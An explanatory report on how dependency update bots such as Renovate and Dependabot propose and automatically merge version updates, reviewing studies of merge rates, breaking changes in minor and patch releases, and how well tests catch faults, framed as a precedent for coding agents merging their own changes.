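# Auto-merged dependency updates as a precedent for coding agents that merge their own changes

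## How does a bot update a dependency and merge the change itself?

Most programs rely on outside software, called dependencies, such as a library that formats dates or a tool that runs tests. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, estimated in *Introducing new ways to keep your code secure* (2019) that 99 percent of new software projects depend on open source code. A dependency's maintainers keep publishing releases to fix bugs, close security holes or add features, and a project that ignores them falls behind. Keeping up by hand means checking for a new version, trying it, finding the release notes and submitting the change. GitHub wrote in *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* that this may take only a few minutes each time, but the minutes add up quickly.

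Update bots are programs that find new versions of a project's dependencies and propose the updates to its developers. Two of the best known, Renovate and Dependabot, both date from 2017. Many teams let some of these proposals merge automatically once set conditions are met, without a person deciding on each one. Developers call this auto-merge. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run tests and propose changes by themselves, now raise the question of whether the code they write should be merged the same way. The rules that teams wrote for update bots are an obvious place to look for an answer.

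### One small update

Suppose a web shop written in JavaScript uses version 1.4.2 of a package called datefmt (an invented name) to print delivery dates. The package's maintainers fix a bug and publish version 1.4.3 on npm, the registry from which most JavaScript projects download their packages.

The three numbers are the major, minor, and patch numbers, in that order, and follow the Semantic Versioning convention. A bug fix that doesn't change the package's public interface raises the patch number, so 1.4.2 becomes 1.4.3. A compatible new feature raises the minor number, to 1.5.0. A breaking change, which makes code that uses the package fail or behave differently, raises the major number, to 2.0.0. Below 1.0.0, any release may contain breaking changes. The package's authors choose the number based on their own judgment, and the registry does not test whether it is right.

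The shop's developers list datefmt in a file, package.json, often as a range such as "1.4.2 or any later 1.x version". Because a range allows different computers to install different versions, npm also writes a lockfile. npm explains in *package-lock.json* that this file describes the exact tree of packages, so that teammates, test servers and deployments all install the same thing. The tree includes transitive dependencies, which are the packages that datefmt uses and the packages those use in turn. An entry typically holds a version, a download address and a checksum. The checksum is a long string that npm computes from the contents of the downloaded file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes.

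In the lockfile, the update to datefmt comes down to three lines going out and three coming in:

```
 "node_modules/datefmt": {
-  "version": "1.4.2",
-  "resolved": "…/datefmt-1.4.2.tgz",
-  "integrity": "sha512-bh5B…",
+  "version": "1.4.3",
+  "resolved": "…/datefmt-1.4.3.tgz",
+  "integrity": "sha512-ITRO…",
```

A line in package.json may change too. The change doesn't include datefmt's new code, however long it is; that code stays on the registry until a computer installs it. Two real updates likewise changed only version numbers and checksums. A Dependabot commit in a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, moved the package word-wrap from 1.2.3 to 1.2.5 by replacing three lines of the lockfile. Word-wrap was a transitive dependency there, so the developers may never have chosen it or heard of it. An update of the command-line tool graphite-cli from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3,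 in a set of build recipes on a server at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), replaced five lines in two files.

The checksum ensures that everyone installs the same file. It doesn't show whether the file is any good, because a malicious release also has a valid checksum.

A bot normally delivers the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that the project can test and review before merging it into the main code. Dependabot adds a description for human readers. When it proposed updating the package lint-staged to version 16.1.4, it included the release notes. The notes, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Bump lint-staged from 16.1.2 to 16.1.4* (2025), list two small changes to type definitions and link to the commits. Dependabot also attaches a short machine-readable block. In a pull request on GitHub (2023) for the package @types/node, the block gives the dependency's name, its type (a direct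 dependency of production code) and the update type (minor). Merge rules are based on these labels. A reviewer who wants to see what changed inside the package has to look elsewhere.

### From release to merge

Renovate runs at whatever interval its operator sets. On each run, it searches the project's repository for files that list dependencies and checks the registry for newer versions, as its author Rhys Arkins explained in an interview, SurviveJS's *renovate*. When it finds datefmt 1.4.3, it creates a branch, a parallel copy of the code where developers can try a change without touching the main copy. By default, it creates a separate branch for each dependency and each new major version, according to Renovate's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, so a risky jump to 2.0.0 doesn't hold up a small fix.

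Renovate edits the version on the branch and has the package manager update the lockfile. It disables the scripts that packages can run during installation because, according to Renovate's *Configuration Options*, a malicious author could use one to steal source code and secrets from the machine the bot runs on. Then Renovate opens the pull request.

The new branch triggers continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. A server installs the dependencies from the lockfile and runs the shop's tests, which is usually the first time datefmt's new code runs in the project. Each job reports a status check to GitHub, green for a pass and red for a failure. The tests can show that delivery dates still print correctly only if the shop has written a test for them.

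Next comes the merge rule. Auto-merge is off in Renovate until a project's developers switch it on, and they usually do so for an update class, a group of updates that the rule treats alike. A rule from the documentation for all minor and patch updates needs only three lines:

```
"matchUpdateTypes": ["minor", "patch"],
"matchCurrentVersion": "!/^0/",
"automerge": true
```

The middle line excludes packages still below 1.0.0. Other rules select development tools or a single named package. Renovate's maintainers recommend auto-merge for any update where a developer would click "merge" anyway, and advise against it where somebody wants to read the changelog or the code first. They say the lowest-risk type of update is "probably" lockfile maintenance, in which the bot deletes the lockfile and has the package manager build a new one from the newest versions that the project's ranges allow. That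 ranking makes sense if the worry is breakage, since every new version falls within a range the developers have accepted. But a single lockfile merge can bring in new releases of many transitive dependencies.

If datefmt's update falls within the rule and the checks are green, Renovate can merge it on a later run, once the branch contains the latest main code. When Renovate does the merging itself, it merges only one branch per run into each target, because merging several in a row is unreliable. For example, two waiting updates often change the same lockfile, so merging one creates a conflict in the other. Renovate then rebuilds the second branch on the new main code, CI tests it again, and Renovate merges it if the checks pass. The maintainers tell users to allow about two hours, but merging can take far longer in a busy repository. If the bot runs hourly and people commit every fifteen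 minutes, the branch repeatedly falls behind main, which delays the merge.

### What counts as passing

Renovate merges an update only after checks have passed. If a project has no tests, Renovate will not auto-merge its updates unless the developers set an option named ignoreTests, and the documentation warns them to reconsider before doing so because the main code may end up broken. Renovate also runs its own checks, such as one that confirms a release has reached a minimum age (a cooldown). By default, it does not count these as passing checks, mainly so that it cannot merge an update based on its own check alone.

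By default, Renovate leaves the merge to GitHub's own auto-merge feature. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, this feature merges a pull request once all *required* reviews and status checks pass. The project's administrators choose which checks are required in the branch protection rules, the settings that govern what may enter the main branch. If they turn on the requirement for status checks but forget to select any, "GitHub might automerge PRs with failing tests", according to Renovate's maintainers. Whether failing tests block an update therefore depends on a setting outside Renovate's own configuration.

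### Pull request or direct push

Renovate can merge in two main ways. In its default mode it opens a pull request and merges that, which leaves a page with the description, the test results and the time of the merge. In branch mode it creates the branch without any pull request, waits for the tests, and pushes the commit straight to the main branch if they pass. It opens a pull request only if the tests fail or are still pending after a long wait, 25 hours by default. The maintainers call passing updates in this mode essentially "silent", because the only sign of them is the commit itself. (Two further settings have Renovate post a comment or add a label so that a different merge bot does the merging.)

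The maintainers suggest branch mode as a way to reduce notifications. Even an auto-merged pull request usually produces two, one when it opens and one when it merges, which adds up in a project with many dependencies. For the same reason, in the default mode Renovate does not assign reviewers to a pull request that it expects to merge, and adds them only if the tests fail. Under either setting, the bot asks people to look at an update only when it fails the tests. Teams that want reviewers on every update can turn that on.

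Branch mode does not work if the project requires a pull request for every change or otherwise stops the bot from pushing to the main branch.

### Supplying the approval

Many projects also require an approving review before anything merges, which would stop a bot from merging its own pull request. On GitHub, administrators can add Renovate to a list of actors allowed to bypass this requirement. On GitLab, another hosting site, one Renovate option sets the number of approvals required for its own proposals to zero, and another has the bot approve them.

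Projects on GitHub that use the hosted version of Renovate can instead install a helper app, renovate-approve. According to Renovate, the app "serves only to submit approving Pull Request Reviews" for the bot's proposals, so that a project can require reviews and still use auto-merge. A second app, renovate-approve-2, is presumably for projects that require two approvals. A code owners file, which names the people who must review changes to particular files, may still block the merge.

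A workflow on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, can also approve pull requests. This meant a user could satisfy the review requirement with a script and merge a change that no other user had reviewed. To prevent this, GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that lets an organisation's administrators stop such approvals from counting. At launch, GitHub let the approvals count by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. In a project's history, an approval on a bot's pull request is therefore weak evidence that a person read it, unless one also checks which account approved it.

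### Merging with Dependabot

Dependabot opens a pull request but does not merge it. Merging it automatically requires GitHub's auto-merge feature, a separate workflow, or both. Someone with write access can enable auto-merge on a pull request that is still waiting for tests or approvals. GitHub disables it if someone without write access then pushes new changes to the branch. The person who enables auto-merge doesn't have to wait for the tests or approvals, but still decides whether to merge each change. Making that decision by rule requires a workflow.

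GitHub publishes sample workflows for this. One of them starts whenever a pull request opens and continues only if Dependabot is the author. It reads the dependency's name and the update type from the labels. If the update is a patch to the package the developers named, it runs a command that turns on GitHub's auto-merge. For datefmt 1.4.3, the workflow would turn on auto-merge, and GitHub would merge the update as soon as the required checks passed. Another sample approves every Dependabot pull request with a single command. Alongside the samples, GitHub advises developers to require status checks, for the same reason that Renovate's maintainers do.

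Teams adapt these few lines. Nais' *dependabot auto merge*, from the platform team of Norway's labour and welfare administration, turns on auto-merge for all updates except major ones, and for GitHub Actions components it includes major updates too. It comes with a script that sets up branch protection, without which the workflow may not behave as expected.

### How the bots developed

The pull-request model is a little older than the two bots that now dominate. Stephan Bönnemann and Christoph Witzko first showed Greenkeeper, then a side project, at a JavaScript conference in 2015. When a dependency changed, it created a branch, started CI and opened a pull request with the details, much as its successors do. Its later owner, the firm Neighbourhoodie (2020), acknowledged earlier services that helped with dependencies but described Greenkeeper as the first to build the process around pull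 requests.

Dependabot's first pull request merged in April 2017, and Arkins released Renovate the same year. He had spent half a day on a browser problem caused by a dependency, then found that a release he had missed already fixed it. No existing service could handle a repository with several packages, so he wrote his own tool. Renovate could auto-merge updates by policy early on. In the SurviveJS interview, Arkins listed features he believed were unique to it, including merging "minor updates only", merging only development dependencies, and merging without a pull request.

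Larger companies took over Dependabot and Renovate in 2019. In May, GitHub announced that it had bought Dependabot. It gave slow patching as the reason, citing industry figures that more than 70 percent of vulnerabilities remained unpatched after 30 days. In November the security firm WhiteSource, now Mend, took over Renovate and made its paid offerings free, as it announced in *Renovate, an Open Source Project for Software Dependency Updates* (2019). Greenkeeper closed in June 2020, and its makers directed their users to another security company, Snyk.

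GitHub meanwhile rebuilt Dependabot as part of its own site. Security updates, which respond to known vulnerabilities, reached all repositories in November 2019. Users had merged more than 776,000 of them by June 2020, when GitHub opened ordinary version updates to public testing, according to *Keep all your packages up to date with Dependabot* (2020). The older app, by then named Dependabot Preview, had offered auto-merge, but GitHub did not carry the feature over to the new Dependabot when it shut the app down on August 3, 2021. In *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!*, GitHub recommended verifying dependencies before merging and pointed users who had vetted theirs to outside apps or GitHub Actions. GitHub's general auto-merge feature, open to any pull request, had left testing that February, according to *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021).

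Until January 27, 2026, a person could have the bot merge a pull request by commenting "@dependabot merge" on it. GitHub then removed that command and four similar ones for merging, closing and reopening pull requests. GitHub (2025) had announced the change the previous October, citing confusion and reliability, and directed users to the site's ordinary buttons, command-line tool and programming interface. The sample auto-merge workflows already used the command-line tool, so the change mainly affected people who typed the comments and scripts that posted them.

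## Which updates did teams let in without review, and how closely did people read the rest?

A merge rule lets some classes of update merge without review and leaves the rest to people. Teams set different cutoffs, but in their published advice they ranked the classes in mostly the same order, from those almost anyone would automate to those almost nobody would.

### From lockfile refreshes to major releases

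Renovate's maintainers rank lockfile refreshes as the lowest risk, and digest pins are about as safe. Projects often refer to an outside component by a label such as "v4", which the component's publisher can later point at different contents. Pinning replaces the label with a digest, a fingerprint of the exact contents, like the checksum in a lockfile. Merging a pin leaves the project running the same code as before, and any later change has to arrive as a new proposal.

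Renovate's maintainers like to automate updates to linters, which check source code for mistakes and untidy style without running it, because a new version often passes with no change to the project's code. If the new version flags a problem, the linter check fails, and a developer can fix the code on the bot's branch and merge by hand. They give the same advice for the test runners Jest and Mocha. A broken test runner will usually fail the pull request that introduces it, although one that silently skipped half the tests would get through.

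Development tools normally stay out of the finished product, so a fault in one is less likely to reach users. They also produce a lot of updates. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022), a large study of Dependabot, found that five JavaScript packages, all mainly development tools, accounted for about one in seven of the bot's pull requests. Some developers surveyed for the study wanted the bot to leave such tools alone because they saw little gain in keeping them current. But the tools run on developers' own machines and on CI servers, where a malicious release could do damage.

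Many Renovate users also automatically merge patch and minor releases from version 1.0.0 on, trusting the versioning convention that such releases won't break existing code. Will Larson of lethain described in *Automatically merging dependabot PRs* how he turned on such a rule for about a dozen repositories at work. Within days, a faulty update merged because a test was missing. He kept the rule and called such failures "valuable pressure to improve the testing quality".

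When GitHub removed auto-merge from Dependabot in 2021, it said that teams using only internal packages, which an organisation writes for its own use, could still automate their merges by other means. GitHub didn't explain why it singled out internal packages, but presumably the organisation's own developers have already reviewed the code in the repository it comes from.

Renovate's maintainers say auto-merge can work for production dependencies, the packages that run in the finished product, if the project has good test coverage. In their example, a team whose tests cover 100 percent of an API's code can merge an update to Express, a popular web framework, if the tests pass. Few projects have such tests, and even tests that run every line may not check every result. GitHub publishes a sample workflow that labels updates to production dependencies, so a team can at least tell them apart from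 other updates.

Teams are least likely to merge major releases without review, because their authors have announced that something may break. In *Dependabot and security pull requests*, Rebatchi, Bissyandé and Moha (2024) asked developers what they wanted from update bots. One suggestion was to allow auto-merge for patch and minor updates "but never for major updates". Others were to automate only security updates, or to keep a list of packages that the bot may never merge.

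Nearly all the reasons in this ranking concern how likely an update is to break something by accident and how soon the team would notice. They have little bearing on malicious updates, since an attacker who gains control of a package can publish a harmful release under a patch number. Internal packages are the only class where the reason is who wrote the code.

### Cambridge's presets

A software team at the University of Cambridge turned this ranking into ready-made settings for the university's developers. The team's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* lists three. "Gentle" merges digest pins, lockfile refreshes and patch releases, which the team calls "the most uncontroversial changes". "Moderate" adds minor releases and has been the default since 10 August 2026. "Disabled" turns auto-merge off for a single project. None of them auto-merges major releases.

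The team tells developers to choose a level by how much they trust their project's automated tests and deployment, with gentle for low confidence and moderate for moderate confidence. It advises against choosing by the kinds of update a level covers, because that list may change. Developers who opt out add a note explaining why. The guide's sample note describes software installed by hand on the university's own servers, with few tests and no staging environment (a copy of the live system for trying out changes).

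A project with poor tests can therefore still auto-merge patch releases under the gentle preset, relying mostly on the version number that the package's author chose. The preset holds back a minor release that arrives as its own proposal, but a lockfile refresh can bring in the same release if the project's version ranges allow it.

The University of Cambridge hosts its code on GitLab and requires someone other than the author to approve each proposal. According to the university's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests*, a second bot, triagebot, gives that approval if the Renovate bot both opened the proposal and set it to merge automatically. Triagebot does not approve proposals that a person set to merge, and its approval lapses if someone pushes further changes. None of these conditions depends on what the update contains. A developer who notices in time can cancel the merge before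 triagebot approves the proposal.

Triagebot approves updates only during the working day, Monday to Friday, so that someone is more likely to be around to revert a bad one. The team therefore relies partly on fixing problems after the merge. Reverting an update can fix a broken page or a failed build, but it helps much less with a malicious release, which may already have copied passwords or keys.

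### Should the bot offer auto-merge at all?

GitHub's public announcement in 2021 gave only one reason for leaving out auto-merge, its general advice to verify dependencies. GitHub also argued, according to He and colleagues, that auto-merge would let malicious packages spread without supervision by project maintainers. Rebatchi and colleagues report that the feature had set off a debate among developers, some of whom also felt they should keep control over every merge into their own projects.

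Renovate's advice is to automate any merge that a developer would click anyway. The University of Cambridge team reasons the same way, writing that auto-merge is "no scarier than clicking that button", which its developers do all the time.

He et al. support auto-merge but take the security concern seriously. They recommend that bots offer to merge an update when CI passes, in projects whose tests are thorough enough to catch incompatibilities. They argue that individual developers shouldn't have to check releases for malicious code, because they usually lack the time and expertise. Instead, registries such as npm should vet new releases and quickly take down malicious ones. One survey respondent, who merged about 60 updates a day, admitted not knowing whether hackers had published any of them, and wished for an authority where people check the changes and mark them secure.

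The dispute depends on whether the person who merges an update would catch a malicious release. GitHub's position holds only if that person looks at the new code, or at least notices something odd. If they only check that the tests pass, removing them makes little difference to security, and Renovate's maintainers are right that the bot may as well do the merging. The answer from He and colleagues also has a gap, because until registries vet every release, a project with auto-merge accepts new versions whether or not anyone has checked them.

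Of the 84 survey respondents whose wishes He and colleagues sorted into categories, 19 asked for auto-merge, the third most common request after grouped updates (29) and support for more package managers (20). Of the 1,823 projects in the study, 206 had dropped Dependabot, but only 27 of those had recorded why. Nine cited too many notifications, and three cited the lack of auto-merge. Most of the projects that dropped Dependabot moved to another automated tool, usually Renovate.

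### From distrust to quick merging

Early users trusted update bots much less. In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (2017), Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 7,470 JavaScript projects on GitHub. Some used the update bot Greenkeeper, some displayed a badge that turned red when a dependency was out of date, and some used neither. The Greenkeeper projects upgraded 1.6 times as often as those with neither tool, and the badge projects 1.4 times as often.

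Developers merged only about a third of the Greenkeeper bot's pull requests. They merged 32 percent in projects that ran CI on the pull requests and 27 percent in projects that did not. Only 24 percent of the builds failed, so well over half of the updates that passed their tests still went unmerged.

The developers had some reason to be cautious. A quarter of builds failed, and developers sometimes had to reverse updates they had merged. The Greenkeeper projects recorded about 136,000 upgrades and 22,000 downgrades, and the downgrades typically came two or three days after the upgrade. Mirhosseini and Parnin also surveyed 62 developers, whose main worries were breaking changes, not understanding what a change would do, and the work of adapting their code. One asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?" The researchers called this attitude "upgrade suspicion", in which a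 single bad experience could make a developer wary of every later update.

They called the other problem notification fatigue. Greenkeeper opened a pull request for each release, and some package authors published several releases in a row, so a project might receive three to five pull requests in quick succession. One popular package went through several versions within minutes, with commit messages such as "oops. forgot to remove debug". Developers who receive too many pull requests may ignore them all. Auto-merge removes most of these notifications, but it gives developers who distrust the updates no new reason to trust them.

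Attitudes looked quite different a few years later. A study by He and colleagues covered 1,823 GitHub projects that used Dependabot, each with at least ten stars, regular commits and at least ten merged Dependabot pull requests. They collected the bot's pull requests up to February 2022, of which 502,752 were regular updates, which replace a version with no known vulnerability. They also surveyed 131 developers from the projects, about one in ten of those they contacted.

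The projects merged 70.13 percent of the regular updates, and the median merge came 0.18 days, or a little over four hours, after the bot opened the pull request. The projects seem to have refused few of the unmerged updates outright. He et al. examined ten closed pull requests with human activity and found that Dependabot itself had closed nine of them, because a newer version had come out or somebody had upgraded by hand.

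Part of the jump from a third to 70 percent comes from the choice of projects. Mirhosseini and Parnin included any suitable project that had received a single pull request from Greenkeeper. He and colleagues required ten merged pull requests, which excluded projects that had tried Dependabot and ignored it. The two studies also looked at different bots. Still, four hours is fast for a volunteer project with several hundred of these pull requests to handle. In the survey, 65.2 percent of respondents strongly agreed, and another 19.7 percent agreed, that they respond fast to a Dependabot pull request "if it can be safely merged". He and colleagues take this to mean that developers merge quickly when the tests pass and otherwise do the update by hand.

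Outside tools, such as a CI workflow or a GitHub app, merged 8.17 percent of the pull requests with no person involved. From the wording, that seems to be a share of all the bot's pull requests, merged or not. If so, these tools made roughly one merge in nine. One respondent wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests".

### Why human review is a weak baseline

These figures don't show whether anyone read the updates. He et al. measured when an update merged, and four hours is enough time to read a page of release notes. But several details suggest that people read little. The median time to the first visible human action on a pull request, such as adding a label, was 0.17 days (about four hours), almost the same as the median time to merge, so merging was probably the first thing anyone did with many updates. Nearly a quarter of the pull requests (24.8 percent)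 came without release notes, and a pull request normally doesn't include the package's new code. About three quarters of the respondents also agreed that these pull requests take little work to review and merge.

Some developers took more care, though nobody knows how many. Several of He and colleagues' respondents used Dependabot only as a reminder, then updated by hand and checked whether anything broke. Developers surveyed by Rebatchi and colleagues said they often updated dependencies by hand on their own machines, and one worried that an update might break the app "in some subtle way my automated tests aren't catching".

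Bots and people merged a large share of updates on the same signal, a passing test result. If auto-merged updates and those merged by people broke projects equally often, that would mean a person's click after a passing test adds little, but not that careful review adds little, because researchers know of hardly any updates that someone read closely. So the update bots' record can't show that code is safe to merge without review. At most, it can show how projects fare when tests and version numbers largely determine what gets merged, whether or not a person clicks merge.

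### Security updates

A project stays exposed to a known vulnerability until it applies the security update. The evidence is mixed on whether people read these updates more carefully than other updates, or at least handle the urgent ones first.

Alfadel, Costa and colleagues studied 2,904 JavaScript projects for *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021). Excluding pull requests that were still open, the projects merged 65.42 percent of the bot's security updates, with a median time of one day. In a statistical model of which merged updates went in within four days, auto-merge, which the older Dependabot Preview still offered, and a project's record of accepting earlier security updates were among the strongest predictors. The severity of the vulnerability and the type of release had no clear effect, even though merge rules carefully separate patch from major releases.

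*Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2023) found a different result on severity. After a year, a low-severity vulnerability was 2.3 times as likely to remain as a critical one. The study followed 4,195 security updates from the newer service built into GitHub, across 978 JavaScript projects. Projects merged 57 percent of the updates. The researchers also traced each vulnerability through its project's history. Merging the bot's update removed 53 percent of the vulnerabilities, developers fixed 30 percent by hand, and 16 percent were still there at the end.

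The two findings may not conflict. Alfadel and colleagues modelled speed only among updates that were merged, while Mohayeji and colleagues also counted vulnerabilities that people left alone. Severity could affect whether developers deal with a vulnerability at all but have little effect on how quickly they merge the fixes they accept. Either way, developers left much of the work to the bot. Manual fixes were fewer than the bot's and considerably slower, often taking months.

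Alfadel and colleagues recommended that projects turn on auto-merge for security updates, arguing partly that these updates rarely break the tests. Their figure for this, 3.2 percent, is the share of unmerged pull requests that developers closed because the tests had failed. It doesn't measure how often security updates break the tests, because it leaves out updates that merged despite a failed test and updates that failed and then stayed open until the bot replaced them.

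Rebatchi and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 401,236 Dependabot security updates, which covered many programming languages and wasn't limited to well-kept projects. Only 25 percent of the updates had merged, 44 percent had closed without merging, and 31 percent were still open. Developers had closed just 8 percent of those that closed without merging. Dependabot had closed the rest, mostly because it had a newer version to propose. Developers therefore seldom reviewed an update and rejected it, and more often left it until the bot withdrew it.

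Dependabot's old auto-merge feature merged 30 percent of the 101,616 security updates that were merged, and 78 percent of those went in within minutes. The 30 percent share is far above the 8.17 percent that He and colleagues found after the feature was gone and teams had to build their own. The samples differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the missing feature, but fewer teams probably automate merging when they have to set it up themselves.

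### What is known since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a count of auto-merge use for 2025 or 2026. In September 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues) still quoted the 8.17 percent, which comes from pull requests more than four years old. That figure also covers only Dependabot. Renovate has auto-merge built in, so its users may well rely on it more.

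Newer merge rates are available for two communities that write scientific software. For Galaxy, a platform for analysing research data, *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) gives a merge rate of 68.61 percent for 790 Dependabot pull requests, with a median time of 0.33 days. For nf-core, a collection of shared data-analysis pipelines, *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) gives 72.13 percent and 0.54 days. Both rates are close to the 70 percent that He and colleagues found. Renovate's pull requests merged much more often in nf-core, at 98.46 percent, slightly above the 96.93 percent for those that people wrote. The figures don't separate automatic merges from manual ones, so Renovate's higher rate could be partly due to auto-merge and partly to the kinds of update it proposed.

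The Galaxy study also compared pull requests with and without a requested reviewer, counting people's changes as well as bots'. The two groups merged at almost the same rate, 86.77 percent with a requested reviewer and 86.26 percent without, but the median time to merge was 0.64 days with one and 0.28 days without. Reviewers may still have improved the code before it was merged, which the merge rate doesn't measure.

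## How well did version numbers and passing tests stand in for review?

A rule such as "merge minor and patch releases once the checks pass" relies on the package author's version number and the project's own test results. Researchers have measured how often each of these misses accidental breakage, mostly with JavaScript packages from npm and Java packages from Maven Central.

### Breaking changes in minor and patch releases

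In 2017 Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser published a large study of Maven Central which suggested that version numbers were a poor guide to whether an update was safe. They compared successive releases of packages up to 2011 and looked for breaking changes, typically deleted functions, in the interface, meaning the functions and data types that other programs can use. They found such changes in 35.9 percent of major releases and 35.7 percent of minor ones, so minor releases were no safer in practice. The rate for patch releases was lower, at 23.8 percent.

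In *Breaking Bad?* (2021), Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues repeated the earlier work with stricter methods. They excluded packages that no outside project used, which made up most of the original data, and replaced a comparison tool whose development had stopped in 2005. Using the original data, they found breaking changes in 72.7 percent of major releases, about 50 percent of minor releases and 24.2 percent of patches. Version numbers gave some indication of risk, but about half of minor releases broke the versioning convention.

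Library authors have since become more careful. In a newer set of 119,879 upgrades, running to 2018, 61.8 percent of major upgrades, 37.9 percent of minor ones and 14.6 percent of patches had a breaking interface change. For minor and patch releases together, the share was 20.1 percent over the whole period, and it fell from 67.7 percent in 2005 to 16.0 percent in 2018. But these releases are so common that they still accounted for three quarters of all upgrades with a breaking interface change.

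A breaking change harms a project only if the project uses the part that changed. Ochoa and colleagues therefore analysed random samples of projects to see whether each one's code would break if it moved to the next release of a package it used. The share that would have broken was 5.0 percent for patch releases, 7.8 percent for minor releases, 11.7 percent for major releases, and 16.8 percent for releases below 1.0.0. These figures support the cutoffs in Renovate's sample rule for minor and patch updates, but the cutoffs achieve less than one might expect, because a minor release was still two thirds as likely as a major one to break a project.

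In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023) studied 384 npm packages picked at random from those that had a test script. They installed each past release in which a dependency had changed and ran its tests, covering 3,230 releases in all. They then examined the 1,276 failures by hand to find the cause. Dependencies caused 450 of them, or 13.9 percent of the releases tested, and 45 of the 384 packages (11.7 percent) had at least one such failure. Minor and patch releases each introduced about 44 percent of these failures.

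| Study | What counts as a break | Measured against | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raemaekers and colleagues | Breaking interface change | Minor and patch releases, Maven, to 2011 | 29.0% |
| Ochoa and colleagues | Breaking interface change | Minor and patch releases, Maven, to 2018 | 20.1% |
| Ochoa and colleagues | A project uses the changed part in a way that breaks | Projects moving to a patch / minor release | 5.0% / 7.8% |
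| Venturini and colleagues | A project's tests fail because of a dependency | Releases of npm packages in which a dependency had changed | 13.9% |

The npm figure looks high partly because one bad update can break many releases in a row. The 450 failures came from 64 separate cases, about seven releases each. If each case is counted once, a new break appeared in roughly 2 percent of the releases tested, and a single release could include several updates. The researchers also removed the lockfiles, so npm installed newer versions of indirect dependencies than the developers had used at the time. Some of the failures may never have occurred in practice. But the count also leaves out any break that the tests didn't detect.

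### One number for every user

Version 1.4.0 of socket.io, a package for live connections between browsers and servers, changed an internal list of connections into a different kind of object. This broke projects that handled it as a list, including the popular test runner karma, but didn't affect projects that never used it. Whether an update is compatible depends on both the release and how each project uses the package, but the package's author sees only the release and has to choose a single version number for all projects.

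Sometimes there is no right answer to whether a change is breaking. Version 4.3.0 of terser, a tool that compresses JavaScript, began wrapping certain functions in an extra pair of parentheses. The compressed program worked the same, but a test in another package failed because it compared the exact text of the output. In *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review of 97 studies, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that users often rely on behaviour the author never intended. They also find that breaking changes come more often from maintenance and design improvements than from new features, which helps explain why even modest releases break things.

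The Maven rates leave out changes in behaviour because the tools behind them compare only interfaces. A function can keep its name and inputs but return something different. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) calls such changes "particularly insidious" because no tool can reliably find them without running the code. They are also common. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites Kong and colleagues, who found that changed behaviour made up 68.1 percent of the changes that npm maintainers had marked as breaking.

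In Java, a project that calls a deleted function usually won't compile, so CI fails even if the project has no tests. A merge rule that requires CI to pass would therefore stop many of the breaks that Ochoa and colleagues counted. If a function's behaviour changes instead, code that calls it still compiles, and only a test can catch the difference. Plain JavaScript has no compiler to catch deleted functions, so a deletion goes unnoticed until code that calls the function runs.

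### How much of a dependency do the tests reach?

In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (2021), Hejderup and Gousios studied 521 Java projects that were well tested by ordinary standards. They listed the calls each project's code could make to its dependencies, then ran the tests and recorded which of those calls took place. In the median project, the tests made 58 percent of the calls to direct dependencies, but in 13 percent of projects they made fewer than a tenth. For calls into transitive dependencies, the median was 21 percent, a rough figure because the list of possible calls includes some paths that the program may never take.

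A test can also run code without checking the result. To measure this, the researchers made about 1.1 million altered versions of dependencies, each with a small fault such as a changed comparison or a plus sign swapped for a minus, and ran the tests of 262 projects against them. On average, the tests caught 47 percent of the faults in direct dependencies and 35 percent of those in transitive ones. In a quarter of the projects, the tests caught at least 80 percent of the faults in direct dependencies.

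Hejderup and Gousios planted faults only in functions that the tests already ran, so these rates overstate how many faults tests would catch in dependency code as a whole. On average, tests ran 55 percent of the calls to direct dependencies. If they catch 47 percent of the faults in the code they run, they catch about 26 percent of all faults in direct dependencies (0.55 × 0.47). For transitive dependencies, where tests ran 26 percent of the calls and caught 35 percent of the planted faults, the figure is about 9 percent (0.26 × 0.35). These estimates are crude because they assume that faults are spread evenly over the calls and, probably wrongly, that projects whose tests reach more code are no better at checking it. Real breaking changes may also be easier to notice than planted faults, since many crash the program.

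The researchers then looked at 22 real Dependabot pull requests from April 2020, comparing the old and new code of each dependency by hand. They judged four updates unsafe, and three of those four had passed the projects' tests. At least two of the three were minor version updates, so a typical merge rule would have allowed them. One of the updates the tests missed changed how Apache Commons Lang, a well-regarded Java library, measures the similarity of two texts, which would have altered the application's logic. The maintainers confirmed that case but not the other three, and 22 updates is a small sample.

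A program that analyses the code can catch some of the faults that tests miss. Hejderup and Gousios built Uppdatera, which finds the functions that changed between two versions and works out whether the project can reach them. It caught 74 percent of the planted faults in direct dependencies and flagged all four unsafe pull requests. It also flagged seven of the 15 safe ones, mostly because it couldn't distinguish a harmless rewrite from a change in behaviour. The tests wrongly failed only one of the safe pull requests. At that rate, a team that used Uppdatera to decide which updates to auto-merge would have to review nearly half of its safe updates, which defeats much of the purpose of auto-merge.

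The weak results for transitive dependencies are evidence against the Renovate maintainers' view that lockfile refreshes are low risk, because a refresh updates transitive packages, which tests cover least. Chen and colleagues conclude that transitive dependencies are the largest single source of breaks that affect users. Each transitive package matters less to the project than one its developers chose, and the project may never call the code that changed. Even so, passing tests are weaker evidence of safety for a lockfile refresh than for a single direct update.

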